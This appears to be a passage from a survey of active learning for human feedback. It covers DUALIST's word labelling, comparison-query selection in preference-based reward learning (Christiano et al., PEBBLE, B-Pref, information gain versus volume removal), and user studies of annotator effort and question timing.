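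DUALIST also spreads the effect of each click to words that nobody has labelled. It uses the word labels to make provisional guesses about all the unlabelled documents, then adds the words in those documents to its counts at a tenth of their normal weight. If messages containing "inning" often mention "bullpen", the probability of "bullpen" in baseball messages rises too.

DUALIST chooses documents by uncertainty sampling and words by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the category. Each word goes in the column of the category where it occurs most often, and also in the column of any other category where it occurs at least 75% as often. The program could update the lists after every click, but it waits until the user presses a button because users found it frustrating when words moved or vanished as they were about to label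 them.

To test the system, five members of Settles's research group sorted university web pages, science messages and film reviews. For each collection, each person spent six minutes with the full system, six with documents chosen by uncertainty sampling, and six with documents chosen at random. The full system learned clearly faster in 13 of the 15 combinations of person and collection. It often reached at least 90% of the accuracy of a classifier trained with every document labelled.

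One reason was speed. Labelling a suggested word took 3.2 seconds on average and typing in a new one took 5.9, while labelling a document took 10.8. People mostly labelled words for the first three minutes and then moved on to documents, perhaps because they had run out of obvious words. Simulations suggest that good words are limited. In three of four collections, labelling 90 more words helped more than labelling 100 documents, but in the fourth, a set of news articles, the extra words did harm because the simulated user had to label weak clues such as "south" for stories about company acquisitions.

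The two exceptions among the 15 combinations involved people who used the word columns in unusual ways. One person never answered any of the program's questions about words in film reviews, and typed in only four of his own. Another found words for course pages easier to recognise than words for the other types of university page, and 71% of his word labels went to that category. Some were poor clues, such as "instructor", which also appears on the pages of teaching staff. Each answer was reasonable on its own, but together they made the program favour course pages too much.

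Uncertainty sampling did not slow people down here, although it had slowed the nurses and others who labelled selected examples. When DUALIST chose the documents, people took about 10 seconds to label one, compared with 12.3 for random documents, and they made an average of one mistake per session instead of 1.6. However, they could skip documents, and they skipped 7.7 per session with the full system and 5.9 with uncertainty sampling alone, but only 2.5 when the documents were random. The selected documents were probably more ambiguous, as theory would predict, and the skip button let people pass over ones they might otherwise have mislabelled. Skipping a document took almost as long as labelling one.

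### Which annotators trained good models

Settles's five colleagues were computer scientists who could guess what sort of word would help a classifier. Settles and Zhu (2012), in *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, repeated the test with ordinary internet users recruited through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. After excluding suspected spammers and people with technical problems, they had 73 participants for the science messages and 98 for the film reviews. Each person used only one version of the system, for six minutes on the science messages or ten on the film reviews.

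The earlier result held up only on the science messages, where people with the full system trained significantly better classifiers than people who labelled only documents. On the film reviews there was no significant difference, and the full system seemed to do slightly worse than uncertainty sampling with documents alone.

People differed widely in how many words of their own they typed in, which the averages don't show. Someone who knows films, for example, may enter "oscar" as a sign of a positive review even though the program has never asked about it. Among the 32 people who used the full system on film reviews, 11 typed no words, 13 typed between 1 and 15, and 8 typed between 21 and 62. Those 8 trained much better classifiers than the others, and also did better than the people who could only label documents.

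Settles and Zhu then used a regression to estimate how each kind of behaviour was related to final accuracy. For film reviews, each word people volunteered was associated with about 0.2 percentage points more accuracy, or about four points for 20 words. For science messages, accuracy tended to be higher when people spread their word labels more evenly over the four topics, though this result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The number of queries people answered, about either words or documents, had little relation to accuracy on either task.

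That last finding is awkward for active learning, which rests on the idea that the learner's own questions are the best ones to ask. The best results came from people who occasionally ignored the program's questions and told it something else. This is consistent with the calculation that a well-informed teacher could teach Simon a concept with fewer examples than Simon's own queries would need.

But people chose for themselves whether to volunteer words. Those who did may have known more about films or tried harder, especially since Settles and Zhu had promised a bonus for the best classifier. The groups were small, and the regressions explained only 46% of the variation in accuracy for films and 33% for science. To find out whether volunteering words causes better results, researchers would have to ask a random half of the users to do it. If it does, prompting users to add their own words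 and cover every category may be enough to fix the weak result on film reviews.

### Trouble choosing what to adjust

DUALIST asks people to link words with categories, but doesn't show them how the classifier weighs those words. Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2011) let people question a text classifier about its decisions. As Amershi and colleagues describe it, a user could ask why a message had gone into one folder and not another. The program might show a bar chart in which the word "job" counted more towards news than towards résumés. If the user disagreed, they could drag the bars to change the weights.

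Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate this way, but all of them ran into difficulties. They had trouble deciding which of several thousand words to change, and understanding why changing one word altered the program's predictions for seemingly unrelated messages.

Both problems come from how such a classifier works. A person who sees a misfiled job application thinks about that message, but the weight of "job" applies to every message that contains the word. Raising it may correct the application but also move a news story about job losses into the résumé folder. The user would need to anticipate these effects across the whole collection, and people use a program to avoid that kind of work. The same mismatch between one message and the whole collection may have contributed to the loss of accuracy in the 2009 experiment with the Enron emails, where the words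 students emphasized became constraints on the whole classifier.

Narrowing people's choices can make it easier for them to say something the program can use. Jesse Vig, Shilad Sen and John Riedl (2011) added a feature to the film website MovieLens that let people answer a recommendation with a request such as "Like this, but less violent". The qualities people could adjust were tags that users had already applied to films, so the program could act on every request it allowed. Amershi and colleagues report that 89% of participants liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it. Those figures measure how much people enjoyed the extra control, not whether they found better films.

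## Query selection in deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

People can often tell which of two attempts at walking looks better without being able to say which joint movements made the difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) relied on this ability to train simulated robots and game-playing programs with deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with neural networks. The only guidance came from comparison queries, which the system chose by ensemble disagreement. On some tasks, this rule led to worse learning than random selection did, even though a program that never misjudged a clip answered the queries.

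### How the system learns from comparisons

Three processes run at the same time. The agent, which controls the robot or plays the game, adjusts its behaviour to raise the score it gets from the reward model. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from recordings of this behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person to compare. The system also retrains the reward model on the person's answers, and the agent then adjusts to the updated scores.

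Queries have to continue throughout training because the agent keeps reaching situations that the earlier comparisons did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally endlessly.

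The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a person prefers the first clip. The system trains three such models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. Their scores therefore tend to be similar for behaviour that many comparisons cover and to differ for the rest. The agent learns to maximise the average of their scores.

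Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula because people make mistakes. If two clips differ by 10 points, the plain formula gives a person a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of choosing the worse one. A single slip of the finger would then count as powerful evidence that the scores are wrong. The researchers assumed instead that 10% of answers are random, so that

P(person chooses A) = 0.9 × P(A preferred to B) + 0.05.

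The probability of either answer now never falls below 5%, and one slip does much less damage.

### The disagreement score

To choose its queries, the system draws ten times as many random pairs as it intends to ask about. Each reward model predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the system keeps the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance. Suppose it has to choose between two pairs:

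| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0600 |
| Pair 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.0017 |

The variance for the first pair is (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) / 3 = 0.06, about 36 times that of the second, so the system asks about the first. Perhaps one clip shows a robot lunging forward and falling while the other shows it standing still, and the models have learned different trade-offs between speed and balance. The person's answer will count against at least one of the models. If the system instead used the entropy of the average prediction, it would pick the second pair.

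Christiano and colleagues call their rule a "crude approximation" and would have preferred to choose queries by how much the answers were expected to improve the agent's behaviour. The rule instead uses variance, which measures how far the models' predictions differ. It also scores each pair separately, so if the agent has stumbled in the same way ten times, ten nearly identical pairs can all score highly, and a person may have to answer almost the same question ten times.

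### The people who answered

Most of the answers came from contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", each with an arrow key. The system recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pair if the contractor chose "can't tell". For the Atari video games, the instructions asked contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused.

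The contractors followed instructions rather than their own preferences. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties. For the games, they had to play for five minutes first and then follow a list of good and bad events. Using set criteria allowed the results to be checked against a known reward, but the answers show little about how people choose by their own standards.

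The average answer took three to five seconds. At that speed, the 700 queries for each robotics task take between 35 and 58 minutes. The 5,500 queries for each Atari game would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours, although Christiano and colleagues report five hours as the longest time anyone spent on a task. They chose the clip length partly to save people's time. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the answering time grew in proportion to the clip, and the researchers looked for the shortest clips for which this was true. They did not report whether pairs with high disagreement took longer to judge than random ones.

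They also trained agents with a simulated teacher, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the eight robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. Human answers did clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which it stood upright. On most of the seven Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers.

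Two games departed from this pattern. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom scores. The contractors rewarded progress towards passing a car, and their agent did better than one trained by the same method on the game's score.

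These comparisons are rough because each result with human answers comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers answered the queries for two robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors' mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and their working hours all contributed to the gap on the Atari games. An oracle would have been available whenever the system sent a query, but contractors signed up for time slots and answered at uneven rates while the agent kept training. Their answers could therefore cluster around whatever the agent was doing at the time. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

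### Disagreement against random selection

Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time to find out what each contributed. In one version they kept the three reward models but picked the queries at random. All of these tests used simulated answers, 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per game.

They published the results as learning curves, one graph per task, with no table of final scores. In the text, they concede that the rule "actually impairs performance" in some tasks, but they do not name the tasks on which it helped or hurt. In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Clarke (2019) writes that selection by disagreement beat random selection on some of these tasks, made no significant difference on others, and did worse on the rest.

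No people took part in the ablation, so human error cannot explain the failures. The rule sometimes failed even with a nearly ideal answerer, so the cause was how it measured uncertainty or the tasks themselves. It could have done even worse with real people if the pairs the models disagree on are also hard for people to judge, but the ablation could not test this.

Better query selection would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A rule that halved the number of queries would have saved about $18 per game.

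A year later, some of the same researchers dropped the rule. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) picked clips at random because ensemble disagreement "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed down the updates to the reward model. Starting the agent off with recordings of an expert playing the game typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Comparisons, by contrast, convey very little information, which Ibarz and colleagues put at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's work.

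### When selection helps

Clarke tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results, again with simulated answers. The first task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Clarke tried four selection rules, including the one from 2017, and none was significantly better than random selection. The task took only about 30 comparisons to solve. With so few comparisons, the reward models' uncertainty estimates are unreliable, so a rule that depends on them helps little.

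Learning also took more comparisons when the program chose ten pairs at a time than when it chose one pair, updated the reward model and then chose the next. One would expect this if the top ten pairs resemble one another. According to Clarke, the 2017 system chose up to 500 pairs at once.

Selection did help in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal square and avoid a lava square. When the agent moved at random, about 95% of clips showed it reaching neither square. With random pairing, only about 10% of queries (1 − 0.95²) would include a clip of the agent reaching either one, and the other 90% would give the person no useful difference to judge. Selection by disagreement found the useful pairs, and the agent solved the task with fewer comparisons, although this result is an average of only three runs.

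Clarke concludes that selection is worthwhile when a task needs many comparisons and revealing clips are rare but common enough to appear among the candidates. Passing a car in Enduro may be too rare to appear in any candidate pair, and a selection rule can only choose from those pairs.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) found a similar pattern. Its method reduces the number of queries mainly by means other than query selection. Before the first query, the agent explores without any reward and seeks out unfamiliar situations, so the first clips people compare show varied and coherent behaviour rather than random twitching. PEBBLE also rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent learns more from each answer.

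Lee and colleagues used a simulated teacher to compare random selection with two uncertainty-based rules, ensemble disagreement and entropy. Both rules worked better than random selection for teaching a four-legged robot called Quadruped to walk, but they did no better on two simpler walking and running tasks, Walker and Cheetah. For a robot arm, the choice of rule made little difference when the task was closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty-based rules generally did better on the harder tasks.

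Some of the harder arm tasks used up to 50,000 queries, which would take a person 42 to 69 hours to answer at three to five seconds each. The researchers answered PEBBLE's queries themselves in the human experiments, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught Hopper a backflip with 50 queries, whereas the 2017 team used 900 to teach it a sequence of backflips. But they did not compare selection rules using their own answers, so the evidence that selection helps on hard tasks comes entirely from experiments in which a program answered instantly and always correctly.

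### Simulated teachers with human failings

Later the same year, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make the simulated teacher more realistic. B-Pref is a set of four standard tasks, two in walking and two with a robot arm, and six simulated teachers:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities |
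| Mistake | Answers like the oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips earn very little reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The thresholds for skipping and for ties rise as the agent improves. Suppose an agent earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, so an average 50-step clip earns 25. Both thresholds are a tenth of that, or 2.5 points. The Equal teacher calls a tie if the clips differ by less than 2.5 points, and the Skip teacher gives no answer if neither clip earns that much. The Myopic teacher multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step further back from the end, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

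None of these teachers simulates a loss of patience over a session. The Skip teacher comes closest, but it skips queries based on what the clips contain, regardless of how many it has already answered. The Myopic teacher gives less weight to the start of a clip, and this effect does not grow during a session.

PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method both learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never give a wrong answer, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. This is a serious weakness, because the Mistake teacher reverses ten per cent of its answers, which is not an extreme rate for real people.

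On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, probably because the Oracle gives the same answer whether one clip is better by 20 points or by a hundredth of a point. A reward model that treats both answers alike will be trained to fit distinctions that hardly matter. A teacher who can say "about the same" prevents this. So when people want to answer "maybe" or "it depends", that answer may be more useful to the learner than the definite one it requested.

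Lee and colleagues also used PEBBLE to compare six selection rules on Quadruped: random selection, disagreement, entropy, coverage (which picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another), and two combinations of coverage with the uncertainty-based rules. In their discussion, they give one overall ranking instead of a separate one for each teacher. Disagreement and entropy performed best, while coverage was no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

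The uncertainty-based rules did best even though the Equal teacher answered more of their queries with a tie. The extra ties support the suspicion that pairs on which reward models are uncertain tend to be close calls, and the rules' performance shows that close calls can still be worth asking about. But a simulated teacher declares a tie without effort, while a person has to watch both clips, look for a difference and decide that there isn't one. B-Pref counts queries, not time, so it cannot show whether the uncertainty-based rules would still do best if that effort were counted.

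### Assumptions that remained

This work went furthest in relaxing the assumption that people always answer correctly. The 2017 system allowed for random errors, and B-Pref measured how much errors hurt learning. However, its Mistake teacher errs equally often on every pair, and its Stochastic teacher's errors depend only on the difference in reward. Real annotators seem to have more trouble with the examples that active learning selects, for reasons that a reward function may not capture, such as a confusing camera angle or a clip that starts in the middle of a fall.

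The systems also no longer required an answer to every query, and could handle ties, skipped queries and "can't tell". But they treated a skipped query only as missing data. Neither the 2017 rule nor those in B-Pref used earlier skips to predict which pairs to avoid, even though a skipped query still takes a person's time.

Researchers kept the other assumptions almost unchanged. The Stochastic teacher can contradict itself, but no one tested whether the contractors did by asking them the same question twice. Researchers still measured cost by counting queries. A person who saw that both clips were bad for the same reason had no key for reporting it. Every simulated teacher answers in the same way from its first query to its last.

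### Tests with real people

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested some of these assumptions with people. *DAPPER* (2025) tested whether people can see the differences they have to judge. The researchers fixed a target in advance and counted whichever of two behaviours was closer to it as the right answer. When the two behaviours were very similar, participants called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference passed 0.3 on the study's scale.

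Participants were therefore fairly good at recognising when they could not tell. If they had been forced to choose every time and had guessed on the indistinguishable pairs, 80% accuracy on the rest would have given an overall accuracy of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62%. Letting them decline keeps most of these guesses out of the data. The researchers then used the measurements to set their simulated teacher's thresholds, which gives them a firmer basis than the round numbers in B-Pref.

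Some newer selection rules avoid pairs that people would find hard to compare. *SENIOR* (2025) favours pairs of clips with clearly different motions. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to represent clips as points, which lie far apart if people can tell the clips apart and close together if they can't. The system mostly keeps pairs that are far apart, then picks the ones on which its reward models disagree most.

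CLARIFY did better than an earlier method, OPRL, on all nine tasks with a simulated teacher that skipped close comparisons, and on eight of nine when the teacher skipped more. With the teacher that skipped more, CLARIFY opened a drawer in 79% of attempts, compared with 47% for OPRL. Mu and colleagues report that CLARIFY also outperformed earlier methods with real labellers, and that people found the options in its queries easier to tell apart.

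This seems to conflict with B-Pref, where the agent learned best under the query-selection rules that produced the most ties. But PEBBLE trains its reward model to give tied clips similar scores, while CLARIFY leaves undecided pairs out of reward model training and uses them only to learn which clips people can tell apart, which helps it choose later queries. Whether a system should avoid close calls depends partly on whether its reward model can use the answer "about the same".

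*Residual Reward Models* (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips and avoid ties. The interface displayed each clip's true score as a guide for doubtful cases. In some comparisons most of them still preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. By a simulated teacher's standard, those answers would be mistakes, but designers collect human preferences to obtain this kind of judgment. Displaying the score weakens the test, however, because the system is supposed to learn the reward from people who can't see it.

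Many of the human labellers in this field are still the researchers themselves. The labellers in *STAIR* (2025) were its authors, who gave 50 answers per task about whether two clips showed the same stage of the task. Clips from different stages, such as a robot reaching for a handle and the robot pulling it, are hard to compare. The researchers shuffled the queries from the competing algorithms so that nobody knew which algorithm had chosen a pair, a precaution other studies could copy.

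*CRED* (2026) recruited 25 people from a university campus to compare robot paths in a tabletop task and a navigation task. In each task, each person answered six queries from each of three query-generation methods, in random order. The researchers left out a fourth method to avoid tiring the participants. They measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one, which shows how much the robot learned from the answers but not how people experienced answering.

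*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) includes a user study that measures both. The robot carries a mug of coffee, and its initial instructions leave one requirement unclear, such as staying away from a laptop. The study compares four versions, combining two ways of generating queries with two ways of presenting them, either with no introduction or with an explanation that names the unclear requirement. After each task, participants rate how easy the queries were, whether they understood their purpose, and whether they could express what the robot needed to learn. These questions are similar to those Cakmak and her colleagues asked Simon's teachers in 2010. Participants also fill in a standard workload questionnaire and rank the four versions. Each participant answers 80 queries in all, while the contractors in 2017 answered 5,500 for a single Atari game.

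## Choosing questions a person can answer easily

Robotics researchers developed a different way of choosing comparison queries, which starts from halving the set of hypotheses. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) generated pairs of trajectories in a driving simulation and asked a person which was better. They used comparisons because they thought people would struggle to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of an arm with many joints, and to give such a motion a numerical score.

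The reward in this work is a weighted sum of a few features. In a later version of the driving task, the features are keeping to the middle of a lane, speed, pointing along the road, and distance from another car. The learner is given the features but not how much the person cares about each, so every possible set of weights is a hypothesis about what the person wants.

The learner assigns each hypothesis a probability and updates it after each answer. Suppose there are two hypotheses, a cautious driver and a fast one, each with probability 0.5. A cautious driver would choose trajectory A with probability 0.9, and a fast driver with probability 0.1. If the person chooses A, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, which leaves 0.45 and 0.05. The total falls from 1 to 0.5, so the answer removes half of the "volume" of hypotheses.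 The learner then rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1.

Sadigh and colleagues searched for the pair of trajectories for which a person's answer would, on average, remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards. In a driving simulation, this method found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose queries actively or did not generate their own trajectories. They also ran a user study.

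### Why the rule can favour identical options

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal is flawed because it gives the highest possible score to a query that shows the same trajectory twice.

For two options, the expected volume removed is

1 − (p_A² + p_B²),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over all the hypotheses. The maximum is 0.5, which the rule reaches whenever both averages are 0.5. If A and B are identical, the cautious driver and the fast driver each choose A with probability 0.5. Whatever the person answers, both hypotheses shrink from 0.5 to 0.25. Half of the volume has gone, but after rescaling the hypotheses are back at 0.5 each, and the learner knows no more than before.

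A perfect search would therefore not rank any useful question above this one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal works in practice because the search is imperfect. It usually stops at a pair that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall, and such pairs can be informative.

Questions chosen to be informative can be very hard for a person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the one a person wants. To halve the range, it asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A person could not see the difference, though an oracle that always knows the right answer could respond. Asking about 2 and 8 would divide the range at the same point, and most people would have a clear preference. People had similar trouble in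 1992 with Lang and Baum's program, which composed images of characters that nobody could recognise.

### The expected information in an answer

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, an older measure from active learning that they applied to comparisons:

expected information = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer under each hypothesis.

The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew exactly what the person wanted, which reflects the person's own uncertainty about the answer. A good query has a high first term and a low second one, so the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

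The table shows three queries for a learner with two equally likely hypotheses. The last two columns give the scores under volume removal and ensemble disagreement, with each hypothesis treated as one reward model.

| Probability of choosing A under each hypothesis | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy under each hypothesis | Expected information | Volume removed | Variance of predictions |
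|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The predicted answer is equally uncertain in all three cases, because the average probability of choosing A is always 0.5. If the person chooses A, the probability of the first hypothesis stays at 0.5 after the first query, but rises to 0.7 after the second and 0.95 after the third. By this measure, an answer to the third query is about six times as informative as an answer to the second.

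Entropy alone and volume removal score the three queries equally. Expected information and ensemble disagreement (the 2017 rule for deep reinforcement learning) both pick the third query and give no value to an exact tie. Researchers describe all four rules as choosing queries by uncertainty, but entropy alone and volume removal can repeatedly ask a person questions they can only answer by guessing. Simulated tests such as B-Pref can hide this difference because a program can declare a tie without effort.

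Two questions can also produce the same disagreement between hypotheses but different amounts of expected information. If two hypotheses give A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the variance is 0.04, the same as for 0.7 and 0.3. The expected information is 0.17 bits for the first pair and 0.12 for the second, because under one of the hypotheses in the first pair the person would find the choice easy.

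Information gain takes about as much computing as volume removal and, like it, chooses one query at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with a finite set of possible queries and no sampling error, information gain gathers at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence of queries if it asks roughly three times as many.

However, "easy" here means only that the rewards are far apart, because the second term comes from a choice formula like Bradley–Terry. The term doesn't account for a bad camera angle, or for two long trajectories that a person has to watch twice. It is also an average over hypotheses, so a question that is easy on average can be hard for a particular person. Someone whose ideal speed is exactly 5 metres per second would find 2 and 8 equally bad, even though most people would find the choice simple. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge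 that their method is only as good as its model of the person, and suggest fitting the model to each user.

### What simulated and real users did

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated users in four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random sets of weights as the users' true preferences, and used each rule to choose from 500,000 candidate pairs. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks.

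Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning choices of the option with the lower true reward. It did much better than volume removal but only slightly better than random pairs, so volume removal seems to have picked unusually hard questions, which information gain mostly avoided. Its advantage was greatest in the early queries, probably because very different hypotheses are still possible then and a clear-cut pair can separate them. Later, the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer for every clear-cut pair, so only close calls are left to ask about.

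The simulated users followed the same choice formula that the learner assumed, so they had difficulty with exactly the questions the formula predicted would be hard. The user study tested whether the same was true of people. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation, and 12 did the reaching task with a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Participants first ranked the features, which were described in plain language. This was meant to make their answers consistent. Each then answered 30 comparison queries, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each query. After each query, they rated how easy it had been to choose, from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

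| | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Information gain queries rated easier | Yes (p < 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.005) |
| Fewer pairs that people could not tell apart | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.005) | Not significant |
| Result of learning preferred | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

For the last row, participants watched two trajectories, one optimised for the reward learned from each rule's queries, and said which better matched their preferences. They favoured the trajectory from information gain. This is better evidence than most studies of query selection provide, because the same people found the questions easier and preferred what the robot had learned from their answers. However, nobody in the user study answered random queries, and the simulations suggest that these would have been nearly as easy. The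 study therefore shows that volume removal produces needlessly hard questions, but it does not show that information gain produces easier questions than random selection. Bıyık and colleagues did not report how long people took to answer.

### "About equal" and when to stop

The participants had to choose one of the two options, but in some simulations users could also answer "about equal". The learner then assumes people notice only differences above some threshold. With a threshold of 1 and two options of equal reward, the formula gives a probability of 0.46 for "about equal" and 0.27 for choosing each option. If the rewards differ by 3, the probability of "about equal" falls to 0.10, and the probability of choosing the better option rises to 0.88.

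The "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning under both rules. With it, volume removal no longer gives two identical trajectories the best possible score. Part of the benefit came from learning from the "about equal" answers. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded them, performance fell in three of the four tasks and hardly changed in the fourth. The option still helped when the learner did not know a user's threshold and had to allow for different values.

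Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when the robot should stop asking questions. They subtract a penalty for each query from the information it is expected to provide, and the robot stops when the result is negative for even the best query. For example, it stops if the best query is expected to provide 0.12 bits and has a penalty of 0.2. Planning further ahead would not change this decision, because each new answer adds less information on average.

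The difficulty is expressing a person's effort in bits so that it can be subtracted from information. The benefit-to-cost ratio used in annotation avoids this conversion. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the amount to subtract on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, for whom the questions stopped close to the best possible moment. One version subtracted less for a query whose options differed mainly in one feature, such as two similar paths at different speeds, since people might find such pairs easier to interpret. The people in the user study answered all 30 queries, so neither the stopping rule nor this version has support from human answers.

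### The order and timing of questions

All these rules score each question separately from the one before it. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argued in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* that the flow of a conversation matters too. They were concerned that questions chosen only for what they teach the robot could slow the teacher down or cause more mistakes.

Suppose a robot has three questions about the fridge and three about the tool drawer. If it always asks about what it is least sure of, it may alternate between them and change the subject five times. Grouping the questions reduces this to one change, so the teacher doesn't have to keep recalling a different set of objects. But if the robot starts with the fridge and the teacher leaves after three questions, the robot will have learned nothing about the drawer.

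Racca and colleagues compared three strategies: uncertainty sampling, a strategy that tried to minimise the teacher's workload by taking account of how the questions followed one another, and a hybrid of the two. After testing them in simulation, they had 26 people answer questions from NAO, a small humanoid robot. They judged the hybrid a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. Racca's doctoral thesis, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), reports that the choice of strategy affected teachers' workload, error rates and response times.

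People needed a compromise because uncertainty sampling did not produce both the best learning and the lightest workload. The experiment also shows that two strategies can ask for the same kind of answer about the same subject and still differ in how quickly and accurately people respond. A fixed cost per query cannot represent that difference. But a robot that stays on one subject may seem repetitive, a complaint one visitor made about Guillory and Bilmes's film website.

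Timing matters as well as order. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their own objects and habits. When the robot initiated the questions, overall workload did not change significantly, but people reported that monitoring the teaching was less of a burden. When it asked during the task, they reported less need to reconstruct the question's context. Concrete questions also saved them from having to work out which of their habits a robot would need to know about. But because they no longer decided what to cover, some could be left unsure whether the robot expected more teaching. Simon's teachers had a similar problem in 2010, when some of those who faced constant questions lost track of what they were teaching.

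### How much work each type of question takes

Reward learning relies on comparison queries partly because researchers expect people to find them easy to answer. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared them with other types of question in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), which extended the earlier division into label, demonstration and feature queries. They kept data from 144 of the 150 online workers they recruited. Half taught a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags, and half helped to caption photographs.

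| | Demonstration | Label | Comparison | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft task | Fly the craft with the keyboard | Give a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Choose the better of two flights | Mark the best part of a flight |
| Photograph task | Type a one-word caption | Give a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Choose the better of two captions | Mark the parts of the photograph that justify a caption |
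| Preference rank, spacecraft | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Preference rank, photographs | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each person answered five questions of every type, and the order of the types was fully balanced. They also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the question took more of the person's attention.

Critiques did worst on nearly every measure. In both tasks, people rated them as the most demanding, most frustrating and least easy to use, and took longest to answer them. But in the photograph task, people reacted to the circle fastest while working on critiques. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on these questions and so had more chances to attend to the circle, which makes reaction time a doubtful measure of effort here.

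In the spacecraft task, comparisons took longer than either labels or demonstrations. People also rated them as more effort than labels and had less confidence in their answers. Part of the reason is that a comparison requires watching two videos instead of one. In the photograph task, people were also less confident in comparisons than in labels or demonstrations. Yet in the spacecraft task they preferred comparisons to labels, so people don't always like the type of query that takes the least effort best.

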